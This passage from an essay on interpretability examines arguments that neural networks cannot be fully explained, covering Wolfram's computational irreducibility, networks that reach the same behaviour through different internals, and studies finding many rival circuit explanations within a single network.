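Cheng also argues that a language model could not explain itself, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem. That theorem limits which statements about arithmetic a formal system can prove. It does not prevent a program from containing a complete description of itself, and programmers have written many programs that print their own code.

Cheng accepts that local, approximate findings about features and circuits are useful for science and safety, and objects only to the pursuit of complete explanation. This position is compatible with nearly all the explanations interpretability researchers have produced so far.

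### Computation without a story

Wolfram's pessimism comes from computational irreducibility. For *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he trained systems much simpler than neural networks so that he could see everything that happened inside them. His "rule arrays" are cellular automata in which each cell uses one of two rules at each step, and training determines which.

One example combined rule 146, which also appeared in Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiment, with rule 4. Under rule 4, a black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are white, and white cells stay white. Wolfram's program searched for a pattern that started from one black cell and lasted exactly 50 steps. It switched the rule at one random place at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

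A lone black cell survives under rule 4 but turns white under rule 146, so a simple way to make a pattern die out after 50 steps is to use rule 4 everywhere for those steps and then apply rule 146 to that cell. Training also achieved this, but usually with a complicated pattern that happened to die out at the right time. Wolfram compares the process to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were available.

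He argues that people can predict or understand a system only if it is computationally reducible, but that such a system cannot use the full power of computation. We can trace every step of a trained network, he says, but we should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of what it does.

The conclusion about prediction is too strong, because irreducibility still permits many limited or approximate predictions, as Tabatabaei Ghomi argued. The conclusion about explanation depends on the further premise that an explanation must be a shortcut to the outcome. Traffic jams are a counterexample to that premise, since we can explain why they move backwards without a quick way to work out where they will form. Irreducibility also doesn't seem to explain why a single output is puzzling, because someone who has run a language model and seen its answer may still not know why it gave that answer.

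Wolfram inferred that his trained systems are irreducible mainly from how complicated they look, which is weak evidence and not a proof. Rule 90 also looks random, yet it has a shortcut. The modular addition network made no obvious sense either until researchers thought of arranging the numbers on circles. ARC's 432-parameter network fits Wolfram's claim better, since much of it still has no known explanation.

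Wolfram himself mentions "one important loophole": every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, where simpler descriptions work, and people build scientific laws from them. He doubts that the pockets in a trained network will coincide with anything people care about. In some cases they have, as with the circles in the addition network and the step in Haiku that stands for Texas. His general argument cannot settle whether they do in other cases, because that depends on the network and the question.

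### The same behaviour from different parts

Philosophers of mind call a mental state multiply realisable if physically different systems can have it. For example, an octopus and a human might both feel pain, although their nervous systems have little in common. An account of pain in terms of human brain regions would then not apply to the octopus. If different internal patterns in neural networks can produce the same behaviour, an account of one circuit may not apply to another network, or even to the same network given another input.

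In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much networks vary. They trained 30 small networks to read a string of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. To find the units that stored this, they swapped activations between runs. Suppose one run has read 1, 0, 1, which has an even number of 1s, and another has read 1, 0, 0, which has an odd number. They copy the activations of a few units from the second run into the first, then feed the first run another 1. Without the swap, it should answer "odd". If the copied units store whether the count is odd or even, it should answer "even".

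All 30 networks were perfectly accurate. The smallest set of units that passed the test more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. He and colleagues found similar variation in six language models with the same design as GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, when the models completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while each of the other five needed two.

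Differences can also arise within one model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us? (2026)* compares circuits made of large components with circuits made of single neurons. The large components were mostly the same across examples of a task, but unrelated tasks used many of them too. The neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. A model may also change how it works while being studied. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers can compensate when researchers remove an earlier one, so a part may normally matter even if removing it hardly changes the output.

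These are good reasons not to assume that a finding about one model holds for another. But they do not show that any of the models is inexplicable. On the contrary, He and colleagues could only compare the networks by finding out something about how each one worked. They also calculated how much evidence such a finding requires. Let D be the average information that one trial gives for distinguishing the network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. If the risk of wrongly accepting the claim must be at most α, the average number of trials must be at least

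log(1/α) / D

With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, this is about 300 trials. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. For example, two networks that always give the same outputs cannot be told apart from their outputs alone, but a researcher who can record or change what happens inside them may need only a few trials. The team tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and established 220 of them. Most of these claims are modest, for instance that some set of at most three heads carries the answer, and fall well short of a full explanation.

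Some explanations can still apply to many networks if they are abstract enough. A glider gun produces gliders whichever cells it is made of, and McCracken and colleagues argued that Clock and Pizza networks share one underlying algorithm. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research (2025)* proposes comparing parts of different models by what they do and when they appear during training. Its case study covers only a simple kind of attention head in closely related models. How widely explanations apply is therefore still largely unknown, and researchers have to test an explanation on each new model they want to apply it to.

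### Rival explanations of one network

Even for a single network, several explanations may pass researchers' tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used two common interpretability strategies to look for every explanation of a network that computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three units each.

In the first strategy, researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the unit's activation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

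In the second strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR, for example, can be computed as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or as "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". Méloux and colleagues chose two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

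Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

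Some of these explanations do not really conflict. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". Both labels follow from the better description that the unit counts the 1s in its input. The researchers' method could not express this description because it allowed only logic gates.

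Circuits that each work alone can also be parts of the same explanation. If two wires connect a battery to a lamp in parallel, the lamp stays on when someone cuts either one. Each wire is sufficient, and a full explanation mentions both. Someone who found only one wire would be wrong to call it *the* reason the lamp is on.

There is some evidence of this kind of redundancy in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions with a hidden middle step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the middle step alone. This often changed the model's preferred answer from the final one (Scar) to the middle one (Simba). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In one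 model, four neurons were enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* question. Among the questions where all 12 neurons together changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 out of 10 cases in one model, 7 out of 10 in another and 7 out of 8 in a third. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer.

Later studies disagree about how much the differences between circuits matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits that five small language models used to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied how common the words were. The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, but each worked well on the other's words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at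 least 99% of their performance. The researchers concluded that the circuits were different samples of one mechanism. They also trained other networks to follow two different rules, and their method detected that difference.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the method instead of the words and reached a more worrying result. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published work. Fewer than half of the combinations yielded a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and their functional agreement was barely above chance. Mahale then converted each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's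 early layers, and the second most common to its late layers.

The two results are compatible. Makou and colleagues used one search method throughout, whereas Mahale's settings included different ways to disable a connection and different measures of success, so some of the circuits are answers to different questions. This explains only part of the disagreement, because 59% of pairs still differed when they used the same measure. Circuits of the same size disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random ones, so chance alone does not explain their agreement. But Mahale studied one model and one task, and nobody knows whether larger models would give the same result. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping equivalent examples can also change a circuit substantially, and proposes methods that guarantee a degree of stability.

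Williams and colleagues do not consider having several explanations a defect in itself. They reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition, just as biologists do not ask whether cells or organs are the real parts of an animal. Different decompositions serve different purposes, and researchers should judge them by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

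This is right about explanations at different levels, but it does not cover the cases that Méloux and colleagues found, because they counted two explanations as incompatible only if both had the same goal and the same way of simplifying the network. They also suggest that incompatible explanations may be harmless if they predict and control the network equally well, and give the example of two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. But they are a problem when they differ on something that matters, such as which part to change to stop a harmful behaviour. Two explanations that have matched on every test so far may still differ on this.

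Further tests can often show which of them is wrong. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a model name capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The obvious explanation was that these neurons carried information about the country in question, but they could also have supplied a signal that the model needed for every question. Yavuz then replaced their activations with those from questions about other countries, and the answers hardly changed. This showed that the signal was nearly constant, and there was no evidence that the neurons held information about particular capitals. Worries like Humphreys's, that a readable representation may be an artefact of the method that produced it, should be tested in the same way.
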